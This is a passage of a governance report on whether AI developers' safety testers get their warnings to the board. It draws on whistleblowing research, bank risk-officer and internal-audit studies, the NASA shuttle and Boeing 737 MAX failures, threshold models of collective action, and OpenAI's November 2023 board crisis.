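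A warning may have to pass through a team lead, the head of research and the chief executive before it reaches the directors. If each passes it on with a probability of 0.9, the directors hear it 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If crisis pressure lowers each probability to 0.6, they hear it only 22% of the time. This can happen without anyone lying, since one person might ask for another test run first and another might decide that the warning is too uncertain for a short board meeting. The warning might also reach the directors in a much weaker form, which this calculation doesn't include.

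A second channel helps a great deal. Suppose the tester can also write directly to a director, and the message gets through with probability 0.6, independently of the chain. The directors miss the warning only if both routes fail, which happens 31% of the time (0.784 × 0.4), so they hear it about 69% of the time, roughly three times as often as through the chain alone.

However, the two routes are unlikely to be independent in a crisis. The threat of a collapsed funding round that silences the head of research may also frighten the tester out of writing to the director. Suppose that half of all crises are mild and half are frightening:

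| | Chain works | Direct channel works | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild crisis | 40% | 90% | 94% |
| Frightening crisis | 3% | 30% | 32% |
| Average | About 22% | 60% | 63% |

Each route is about as reliable on average as before, but the chance that the directors hear the warning has dropped from 69% to 63% because the routes now tend to fail together. In the frightening crises, when the directors most need the warning, they hear it less than a third of the time. Both routes also start with the same tester, so if she writes nothing, neither can deliver a warning.

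The losses along the chain can affect whether she writes at all. If she thinks the directors will never hear her warning, she may feel less guilty about keeping it to herself. A rough way to include this in the reporting condition is to multiply M by the chance that the directors hear. In calm times she needs 8 months' worth of reasons to speak. With a 73% chance of being heard she has 9.3 and reports, but with a 22% chance she has only 4.2 and stays silent, even though management has little at stake. The direct channel raises this to 8.9, which is just enough in calm times but not in the crisis with the smaller share, where she needs 10. This adjustment probably overstates the effect, since some people speak up to keep a clear conscience whether or not anyone listens. Still, it suggests that a board that cuts the share also has to convince staff that their warnings will reach it.

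### Professional identity and mission

Many people don't treat honesty as a trade, which is the strongest reason to distrust this arithmetic. Akerlof and Kranton (2005), in *Identity and the Economics of Organizations*, argue that workers' image of themselves in a job and their ideal of how to do it can be a major incentive. One of their examples is an army officer who feels bad about himself when he falls short of what an officer should be. They think this motivation is ideal where effort is hard to observe or reward. That describes safety testing well, because directors can't easily tell whether a tester who found nothing looked hard. A strong professional identity means a large M in the reporting condition.

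They also point out that supervisors may give the principal information but can create rifts in the workforce and weaken people's own motivation. A board that sends someone to check on its testers might learn more from that person but find that the testers tell it less.

The best evidence that conscience matters comes from a survey of US government employees. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed 42,020 responses. Of the employees who had seen illegal or wasteful activity in the past year, 1,764 reported it to someone who could act and 1,312 did not report it. The analysis excluded another 601 who had told only friends, family, co-workers or an unknown party. Moral concerns predicted who reported even after the analysis accounted for the workplace and the situation. According to Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out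 of a Sense of Morality*, moral concerns mattered more than fear of reprisal.

This suggests that protection and pay don't explain everything. But US agencies don't give their staff shares, so the survey can't show whether conscience would outweigh a large financial stake in silence. People also overestimate their own courage. Dungan and colleagues note that people claim to be readier to blow the whistle than they are, and cite an experiment in which only 9.4% of participants did so when they had the chance. So a developer shouldn't put much weight on a tester's promise to speak up, even a sincere one.

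Workplace factors, such as whether an agency taught its staff how to disclose wrongdoing, had a somewhat weaker link to whether people reported, but they were the only significant predictors of whether people reported internally or externally. A clear route to the board might therefore do more to keep warnings inside the company than to prompt them.

In the survey, concern for the fair treatment of people outside the organisation was also associated with reporting, while loyalty to the organisation was associated with silence. Loyalty in this everyday sense can conflict with loyalty to an accountable body. Van Houwelingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) add that whistleblowers may have to choose between different loyalties, and suggest that reminding people of the wider groups they belong to could make it easier to speak up.

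A company's mission can strengthen either loyalty. A tester who joined an AI developer to protect the public may find it unbearable to stay silent. A second tester with the same motive may believe that a delay would give the lead to a more reckless rival, and conclude that it is responsible to keep quiet about an ambiguous result. Her M then falls just as management's stake rises, even if she owns no shares in the company.

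### Rewards and false alarms

To get a report in the example's crisis by paying for it, a board would have to raise the reward R from 2 months of pay to 16, given the original share and half-working protection. The same reward would be available in calm times, when a report costs only 8 months of pay. Someone with a trivial result and no guilt about ignoring it would then gain by reporting it, and so would everyone else on the team. The directors would soon have more warnings than they could investigate, and overloaded directors tend to approve whatever management recommends.

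Paying testers only for warnings that turn out to be correct would discourage this, but it would also teach them to wait until they are nearly certain, which in a crisis could easily be too late. Testers should warn about a model that has a 10% chance of helping somebody build a weapon, even though nine out of ten such warnings will look like false alarms.

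## What banks, internal auditors and aerospace show about reporting lines

Banks employ a chief risk officer to work out how much the bank could lose and to object when its bets get too large. The job resembles a control team's because the risk officer has to tell colleagues to give up some profit. In 2006, some of these officers reported to the board and others to the chief executive. The financial crisis then hit all these banks at roughly the same time, so researchers could compare the two arrangements.

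### Thirteen banks in the financial crisis

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on how 372 US banks were run in 2006 and how they fared afterwards. Their main measure of performance was the return from holding a bank's shares from July 2007 to December 2008. They also used return on equity, defined as the bank's total profit for 2007 and 2008 divided by its shareholders' equity at the end of 2006.

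Only the larger banks published enough detail to show whom the risk officer answered to, so this part of the study covers 85 banks. The risk officer reported directly to the board at seven banks and to the chief executive at six. The other 72 had neither arrangement. According to Aebi and colleagues, most banks at the time had only a head of risk, who usually reported to the chief financial officer.

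The table gives estimated differences from the other banks, adjusted for things like size, capital and board make-up. The ranges come from different versions of the analysis.

| Measure | Risk officer reports to the board | Risk officer reports to the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Share return over 18 months | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 28 to 37 percentage points lower |
| Return on equity | 7 to 10 percentage points higher | 12 to 17 percentage points lower |

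These effects are probably too large for the reporting line alone to explain. An investor who put $100 into the average bank of the 85 had about $74 left at the end. Taking the low end of each range, the investor would have had about $98 if the risk officer reported to the board and about $46 if the officer reported to the chief executive. With only seven banks in a group, a single bank whose shares did 70 percentage points better for an unrelated reason would raise the group's average by 10 points.

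Some of the study's other results may be more useful to a board. Giving the risk officer a seat among the top executives made no detectable difference to share returns. Banks with a risk committee had returns about 31 points lower in the main version, but each meeting the committee held in 2006 was associated with a return about 5 points higher. By those figures, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year for its bank to do better than banks without one, and the average committee met about four times. These numbers are shaky for the same reason as the others, but they are consistent with the suspicion that a dotted line to a committee is of little use if the committee seldom meets.

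Banks with more independent directors, or more directors who had worked in finance, did no better in the crisis and sometimes did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed their banks to make money for shareholders by taking risks that later went wrong. A risk officer with direct access to such a board would have been warning people who wanted to take those risks. They also accept that a powerful risk officer may reduce a bank's profits in normal times, which could make directors less willing to listen to the officer after several good years.

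### An index of rank, pay and attention

The other well-known study of the period is often a better guide, although it leaves the reporting line out. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, followed 72 large US bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007. They scored each one on a risk-management index with six parts:

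- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether at least one independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether the committee met more often than the average one

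A statistical method called principal component analysis combined the six parts into one score, based on how they varied together. The main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7%.

Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11% less tail risk during it, and their shares and profits did better. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was between 5% and 13%, with the larger figure coming from comparing each bank with itself in other years. These effects are much more believable than a 50-point gap in share returns. An initial link between higher scores and smaller holdings of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis faded once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding a disproportionate amount.

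None of the six parts records who the risk officer reports to. In an earlier version of the paper, Ellul and Yerramilli recorded whether the main management risk committee reported to the board or to the chief executive. They found no information for slightly over a quarter of their observations, assumed that those committees reported to the chief executive, and left the measure out of their main index because of the possible bias. So the study is evidence that rank, pay and directors' attention matter, but it provides very little evidence about reporting lines.

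When Ellul and Yerramilli split up the index, the two parts about the board's risk committee were mainly associated with lower tail risk, healthier loans and better share returns in the crisis. The risk officer's relative pay was mainly associated with higher profits. An active committee with some expertise may therefore do more good than a grander title for the person who reports to it. The share of the banks with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, when the crisis was at its worst.

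### Why the line may not be the cause

Imagine two banks, one with cautious directors and one with reckless ones. The cautious directors turn down risky loans, and they ask the risk officer to report to them because they want to hear about danger. In a crisis their bank does better. A researcher would find that the reporting line is correlated with better results, but having the risk officer report to the directors at the reckless bank might change nothing, because they would ignore the reports.

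Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation. The banks with the worst losses in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had good reason to strengthen their risk management afterwards, but they didn't strengthen it more than other banks did, and their risk management scores were lower in the following years. A bank's attitude to risk seems to last, and it probably shapes both its loans and the power of its risk officer.

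The bias could also run in the opposite direction. A bank that plans to take large risks might hire a strong risk team to manage them. Strong teams would then be more common at risky banks, which would make them look less useful than they are.

Both studies tried to address these problems. Aebi and colleagues used data on the banks' structure from before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines. Their results for the reporting lines also held when they accounted for how 75 of the banks had done in the 1998 crisis. But they say they had no valid way to rule out hidden differences between the banks. Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of a similar size had strengthened their risk management after 1998, which should have little to do with that bank's own attitude to risk. Banks with higher predicted scores still had lower tail risk.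 This makes it less likely that attitude to risk alone explains the result, but the score doesn't include the reporting line.

Neither study measured whether anybody told the truth. A bank whose risk officer had a direct line to the board might have done well because the officer reported honestly, because the directors examined the loans themselves, or because the chief executive behaved more carefully when the officer could go directly to the board. Only the first is the kind of loyalty that matters for a control team.

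### Auditors who feared the audit committee

An experiment avoids the problem of cautious banks choosing cautious structures, because the researchers decide who reports to whom. Norman, Rose and Rose (2010), in *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, gave 172 experienced internal auditors a case to assess. The researchers varied the risk of fraud and whether the auditor would report to management or to the audit committee, the directors who oversee the company's accounts and auditors.

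Auditors felt more personally threatened when they reported a high risk to the committee than when they reported it to management, and this led them to rate the risk lower when reporting to the committee. The usual advice predicts the opposite, that auditors will be franker with the committee. Directors who had insisted on a direct line would have received a milder account of the risk than the managers they were trying to check.

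One likely explanation is that a warning to directors is harder to take back. An auditor can raise a suspicion with a manager and drop it if it turns out to be wrong. Raising the same suspicion with the committee can start an investigation and embarrass managers who still control the auditor's daily work. In terms of the reporting condition in the previous section, a line to the board can increase the loss from retaliation as well as the chance that a warning gets through.

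Norman and colleagues also tested whether auditors judged fraud risk better when they broke it into parts and assessed each one separately. This didn't bring the expected benefits either, so a developer probably can't rely on a more detailed form to prevent softened findings.

The auditors were responding to an invented case, so their jobs were not at stake. The result could understate the effect, because people may be braver on paper than at work, or overstate it, because they may imagine threats that a decent committee would never make. A report described in Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal auditors face intense political pressures to influence findings* found that internal auditors had in practice faced threats of dismissal, physical threats, and quieter pressure such as cuts to their staff and budgets. The report advised them to build strong relationships with the audit committee,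 which is sensible but may not be enough.

Other research is mixed. Stewart, de Zwaan and Subramaniam (2009), in *Internal audit involvement in Enterprise Risk Management*, studied 117 certified internal auditors and found that a strong relationship with the audit committee didn't seem to affect their willingness to report a problem. In a later experiment, described in *Effects of reporting relationship and type of internal control deficiency* (2018), auditors were somewhat less likely to report a serious weakness in an ordinary process when management had the main influence over them. But oversight by the audit committee may lead them to under-report weaknesses in the committee itself. If so, auditors tend to be lenient with whoever has power over them, and having them report to the board mainly changes who that is.

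Auditors' career plans may matter as much as their reporting line. Many companies use internal audit as a training ground for future managers, and some experiments suggest that auditors on that path lean towards management's view or are less ready to report fraud. But Chacko found that auditors on that path made much the same judgements as career auditors, whether they reported to the head of the audit committee or to the chief financial officer. AI testers often hope to move into research or product teams, so it would help a developer to find out which of these results applies to its own staff.

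### The warnings before Challenger and Columbia

The official inquiries into two space shuttle disasters show in unusual detail what happens to a warning when a real launch is hours away, which experiments with auditors can't do.

On the evening before the shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made its booster rockets, recommended against launching at temperatures below 53°F (12°C). They feared that the rubber rings in the boosters' joints would not seal properly in the cold. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected strongly. Thiokol's managers then left the conference call to talk among themselves. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into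 the flight, and all seven people on board died.

The presidential commission chaired by William Rogers found that the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know about the engineers' objections. Marshall's managers hadn't passed them on because they considered the matter closed at their level. Nobody had thought to invite the safety staff to the call.

The commission recommended a new safety office at NASA headquarters whose head would report directly to the agency's administrator, and NASA created one that year. The office was still in place in January 2003, when a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing.

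Engineers worried about the wing tried three times to get pictures of it in orbit. The mission's managers asked whether the pictures were a formal requirement, couldn't find anyone who said they were, and dropped the idea. One engineer wrote an email protesting the decision, showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers. When the engineers finished their analysis, the managers heard a summary that left out most of the uncertainty. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, again killing all seven people on board.

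The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that managers in effect expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe. The engineers needed pictures to prove anything about the wing, but couldn't get them without first showing that they were needed. A control team can end up in the same position if managers refuse it computing time for a test because it doesn't yet have evidence of a danger.

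### NASA's independent technical authority

The safety office that NASA set up after Challenger reported directly to the head of the agency, but it had little power or information, and it failed. The Columbia board attributed the failure to the office's lack of direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centres, who were also funded by the programmes they were supposed to check.

So the board went further and recommended an independent technical engineering authority. The authority would be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements, and only it could grant a waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting one of them. It would also decide which events counted as abnormal and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A programme manager could still argue with the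 authority but couldn't cut its funding or waive a requirement without its approval.

NASA set up a version of this by early 2005 under its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to named specialists. The following year, it moved much of the authority into its centres' engineering departments. Engineers there have a reporting line to the agency's chief engineer that is separate from the programme managers' line, and a dispute can go up both lines to the administrator. The arrangement is less independent than the board wanted, since the centre directors depend on the programmes for work. But it has lasted, and NASA now has separate technical authorities for engineering, safety and health.

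The new arrangement had a hard test in June 2006. NASA's two most senior specialists, its chief engineer and its head of safety, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off the tank. Michael Griffin, the administrator, overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and came home safely, which doesn't show that the two were wrong. Unlike in the Challenger case, the person who took the risk knew about the objections. Everyone involved behaved as loyalty requires, but this did not prevent a launch that both specialists had opposed.

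### Boeing's certification staff

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers' employees do much of this work on its behalf. At Boeing these employees had a duty to the FAA, but Boeing paid them, and from 2009 it also selected and managed them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software to push the nose down repeatedly. In September 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known about a worrying simulator test and hadn't told the FAA. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, a delay that Boeing thought could be catastrophic. The committee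 also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the certification staff who replied said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Boeing was under pressure to quickly match a fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus, its main rival. It had also promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need expensive simulator training. A certification engineer who questioned the software too closely could have threatened that promise.

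Until September 2019, most Boeing engineers reported to the managers of their business or aircraft programme, who had deadlines to meet. Boeing then changed the reporting line so that engineers would report up to the chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive. It also created a safety organisation whose head would report to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board.

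In 2024, an expert panel that Congress had ordered the FAA to convene found that changes to the management of the certification staff had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first. Boeing had moved one part of the bundle described at the start of this report but left others in place.

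In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory hadn't put back the bolts that held it. The accident is weak evidence about the engineers' reporting line, which never covered the factory workers, though it is sometimes taken as proof that the reforms failed. It suggests that a company can fix the reporting line for one group of staff and then have an accident that starts in another part of the company.

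### What carries over to AI developers

Parts of this evidence apply fairly directly to AI developers. NASA's engineers and Boeing's certification staff both had a formal duty to raise problems while someone else controlled their funding, and an AI developer can easily recreate that arrangement. The question of whether someone must prove safety or prove danger is also much the same for a shuttle wing and for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

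The bank results are harder to apply to AI companies. When a bank makes a bad bet, its shareholders lose money, so even selfish directors have a reason to want a warning. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people outside the company. A board could hear an accurate warning, decide the company would probably survive, and go ahead. Returns on bank shares can't measure how well a reporting line protects outsiders.

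A bank's risk officer is also backed by regulators, who can inspect the bank's records, question the officer and restrict the bank's business. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve required the chief risk officer at large US banks to report directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. A risk officer who loses an argument can warn that supervisors will ask about it at the next inspection. The head of an AI control team can point to the EU's rules or California's reporting law, but no regulator has comparable staff who examine AI developers from the inside year after year.

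An internal auditor who refuses to change a finding can point to a professional rule that thousands of other auditors follow, and can find work in almost any industry. AI testers have no professional licence, and people still disagree widely about what makes a good test of a dangerous capability, so a manager can describe a tester's refusal as a difference of opinion. A tester who resigns over it may find that most suitable jobs are at rival developers under the same pressure.

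Both kinds of support have limits. Boeing had thousands of professional engineers and a regulator with strong legal powers, but the regulator relied on Boeing's own staff to tell it what was wrong. An AI regulator that learns about dangerous models mainly from the developers' control teams would depend on the loyalty of those teams just as much as a board does.

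## Whom staff follow when the board and the chief executive disagree

The NASA specialists who lost the argument over Discovery's launch still knew who ran the agency. When a board fires a popular chief executive who wants the job back, staff may not know who will be in charge by the end of the week, and the outcome depends partly on what they do. Each employee also has to consider what colleagues will do, since staying with the board while everyone else leaves means keeping a job at an empty company, and an employee who walks out alone gives up the job without bringing the chief executive back.

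### How one person can change the outcome

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices that depend on how many other people make them. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person joins them, because the benefits of joining then outweigh the drawbacks.

His main example is a riot among 100 people in a square, whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and soon all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the person with threshold 0 now riots alone, because nobody else is willing to be second.

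Granovetter warns that what a crowd does can be poor evidence of what its members wanted. Anyone who saw only the results would wrongly think that the first square was full of radicals and the second full of law-abiding citizens.

More generally, let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops when F(r) = r. Small changes can matter a great deal here too. If 100 thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about four people join. With a standard deviation of 13, nearly everyone does.

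A simplified version for a company, which isn't in Granovetter's paper, shows where a threshold might come from. Suppose an employee's job and shares are worth E months of pay if everyone stays, and lose value in proportion to the share x of colleagues who leave. Another employer offers a job worth J. Leaving pays once

J ≥ (1 − x)E

so the employee's threshold is 1 − J/E. If E is 40 and J is 4, this person leaves only after 90% of colleagues have gone. If a rich company offers something worth 30, the threshold falls to 25%. An offer to the whole staff lowers everyone's threshold at once, so it can start a mass departure even if nobody has changed their mind about the board.

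### Coups and the organisation chart

Army officers face a more dangerous version of this choice during a coup. In *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants to explain why about half of coups fail. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, officers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

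Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer mainly wants to end up on the same side as the others. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that his argument draws on common knowledge, meaning that each officer must hear that the coup is winning and believe that the others have heard it too. According to a review in Australian Outlook, the plotters win by making their victory seem inevitable, if necessary by bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined. Singh calls this "making a fact". Coups by higher-ranking officers also succeed more often.

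An organisation chart can provide this kind of common knowledge. Everyone at a company knows that the board can fire the chief executive, and knows that their colleagues know it too. With no better information, staff can reasonably guess that others will follow the board, and each person who acts on that guess makes it more accurate. But this works only while people expect each other to respect the chart. Once staff see senior managers ignoring the board, they can no longer use the chart to predict who will win, even though it still shows the formal rules.

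The comparison with coups has limits. An officer who picks the losing side may be shot, while an AI engineer can usually find another well-paid job. A board with the legal right to fire a chief executive also isn't staging a coup when it does so. But it still has to convince people that its decision will last, and the chief executive may be trying to convince them that it won't.

### The evidence against Sam Altman

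The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI had six directors in November 2023. Three worked for the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who also helped lead a team working on the safety of future models. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were outsiders. A majority of the directors could fire the chief executive. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but neither it nor any other investor had a vote.

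The directors had already spent part of the year arguing about who should be on the board. WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’* reports that Brockman later testified that he had supported removing Toner, and removing D'Angelo or at least excluding him from some decisions. Sutskever testified in a deposition on 1 October 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it wasn't feasible until several other directors left (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*).

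The outside directors got information through a second channel. Sutskever sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever used a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He didn't send the memo to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

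Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially added to the board's own, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). She also testified that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from social media, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*. Murati complained that Altman told different people opposite things, in testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman rejected this description of him at the trial, as reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026).

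The memo was weaker than its length suggests. One part accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the DSB, a board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever hadn't checked this with Kwon. In his deposition he couldn't say whether the model in question, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review. He hadn't spoken to the other witnesses the memo named, and he didn't recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". If the directors had published the memo, Altman's supporters could have attacked it as second-hand.

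### From 16 to 22 November 2023

Field reports that on Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that fired Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. The board announced the decision on Friday. It said Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day. According to Brockman, Murati was the only manager who knew about the firing in advance.

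Murati didn't defend the decision. Toner testified that Murati had been unwilling to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" it, and didn't understand how much her own support would help to legitimise it. In Toner's words, Murati was waiting on the wind and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The board needed her support to make its decision look final, but she wanted that finality before she committed herself.

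*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) cites reports from Saturday that the directors already wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and staff. Hundreds of employees posted hearts online in support of Altman.

At a meeting after the board fired Altman, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if he didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. She may have been making a serious point about a nonprofit that existed to benefit humanity, but an employee who heard it would have had good reason to look for another job.

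That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over. By Sutskever's account, the other directors were much more open to this than he was, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

On Sunday 19 November the board announced that it stood firmly by its decision. It also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Over 14 hours that night and the next morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages, which later became evidence at the trial. She told him that the directors had explained all their reasons to her and were convinced he had to go. The messages also mention that she had rehired him, with D'Angelo's knowledge.

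On Monday Microsoft said that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research lab. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to everyone else at OpenAI. Staff also had money at stake, because Altman's removal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### The staff letter and the settlement

The same Monday, staff published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They wrote that the board's conduct showed it lacked the competence to oversee OpenAI, and they rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. They also asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Murati signed first, and Kwon and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, were near the top.

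Counts of the signatures differ because the list kept growing. The first reports on Monday gave about 500 names. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700 employees for that day, while Field gives more than 750 within days. The figure of 700 employees must be too low if more than 750 signed, and other reports put the workforce at about 770. By that count, around 97% signed and at most about 20 people did not, so most of the safety staff almost certainly signed too.

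Sutskever was among the signatories, although he had signed the document firing Altman only four days earlier. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he said at the trial he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Early on Monday Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief, that the board was close to resigning. When Scott asked whether it was real this time, she said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed.

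The directors also came under pressure in private. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said one of the company's lawyers had tried to intimidate her. Microsoft, a supplier and investor with no vote, was also helping to choose the new board. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors for a board under a returning Altman and had objected to at least two of them, though he described these views as suggestions, according to AI News' *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* (2026).

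By Wednesday 22 November the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, both without their board seats. Altman regained his the following year. Sutskever had voted for the reinstatement, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). D'Angelo stayed on as a director, joined by Taylor and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Taylor and Summers then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct hadn't required his removal.

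### What moved people's expectations

Staff could see most of these events as they happened, and several would have made the board look less likely to win. The middle column below is an interpretation based on the threshold model, because nobody surveyed the staff that week.

| What staff saw | What it suggested | Would a different reporting line have changed it? |
|---|---|---|
| An accusation without examples | The board couldn't defend its decision | Possibly, if more staff had known the evidence |
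| Reports that the board wanted Altman back | The decision might not last | Probably not |
| Murati supporting Altman | Managers wouldn't carry out the decision | No, she already answered to the board |
| Microsoft's job offer | Leaving was safe | No |
| The share sale in doubt | A victory for the board would be expensive | No |
| Hundreds of names on a public letter | Almost everyone might leave | No |
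| Sutskever's signature | The board was splitting | No, he was on the board |

As interim chief executive, Murati reported directly to the board, and Sutskever was a member of it. No reporting line could have brought either of them much closer to the directors, yet both signed a letter telling the directors to resign. For anyone designing a control team, this is the most important fact in the episode. A direct line had helped the directors hear the truth from Murati and Sutskever, but it didn't make either of them stand by the decision that followed.

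The three outside directors could still outvote Sutskever after he signed. In the threshold model, his change of side matters because it would affect what other people expected to happen. Murati's message to Scott fits this well, since she treated Sutskever's signature as a sign that the board was about to give up.

The letter worked much like "making a fact", except that it involved no bluff. Its list of names showed each reader how many colleagues were willing to threaten to leave, while the hearts on social media had shown only that many people liked Altman. Senior managers' names were at the top, so people further down had little reason to worry about being among a handful of rebels.

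The share sale probably pushed people towards signing, though not necessarily towards leaving. Employees who moved to Microsoft could lose a good deal of money on their OpenAI shares, but those who only threatened to move might keep everything, because if enough people signed for the threat to work, Altman would return and the sale could go ahead. It isn't clear how many of the 750 would have left if the board had refused to give in.

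Most signatories weren't disloyal in the sense this report uses. They told the board what they thought and said they would resign, which employees are entitled to do. Murati's case is harder to defend. If she used her position as interim chief executive to rehire the man the board had just fired, she was reversing its decision, although it is harder to say she was going behind the board's back, because D'Angelo knew.

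A different reporting line might have helped most before the firing, by helping the directors understand the staff. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". He said he had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley earlier that year and saw McCauley at the office about as often as the board met. Directors who spoke regularly to safety staff and engineers would probably have learned that firing Altman without an explanation would cause a revolt. They might also have had a few dozen people who knew the evidence and would vouch for it on Friday afternoon. In the riot example, removing one person with a low threshold is enough to stop everyone else, so even a small group that stayed with the board might have mattered.

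### Why the staff sided with Altman

Many people close to the events blame the way the board handled the firing. Nadella called it "amateur city" and testified that he never got a clear account of what Altman had not been candid about. Sutskever, who still defends his reasons for the firing, told the court that his fellow directors had rushed it, lacked experience and accepted poor legal advice, according to AI News. This explanation is convincing for ordinary staff, who had only one sentence to go on. It doesn't explain what Murati and Sutskever did, because they had supplied much of the evidence and would have learned nothing new from a better announcement.

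The signatories' own explanation is that the board was wrong. They had worked with Altman for years and thought the firing had damaged the company and its mission. Some had been posting their support before Microsoft offered them jobs, which suggests the offer didn't create that support. But some of the 97% of staff who signed may not have reached this view independently. In Granovetter's example, all 100 people riot, though only one would have done so alone. The first signatures are better evidence of sincere belief than those added when there were already 600.

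The board that took over in November 2023 also defended Altman. In May 2024 Toner and McCauley publicly defended the decision to fire him, and Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that Altman had withheld information from the directors, including his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. The new directors replied in *The Economist*. According to *OpenAI board defends CEO Sam Altman against allegations made by former members* (D'Cruze, 2024), they said the review had found that the firing wasn't about the speed of AI development or about statements to investors or partners, and that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

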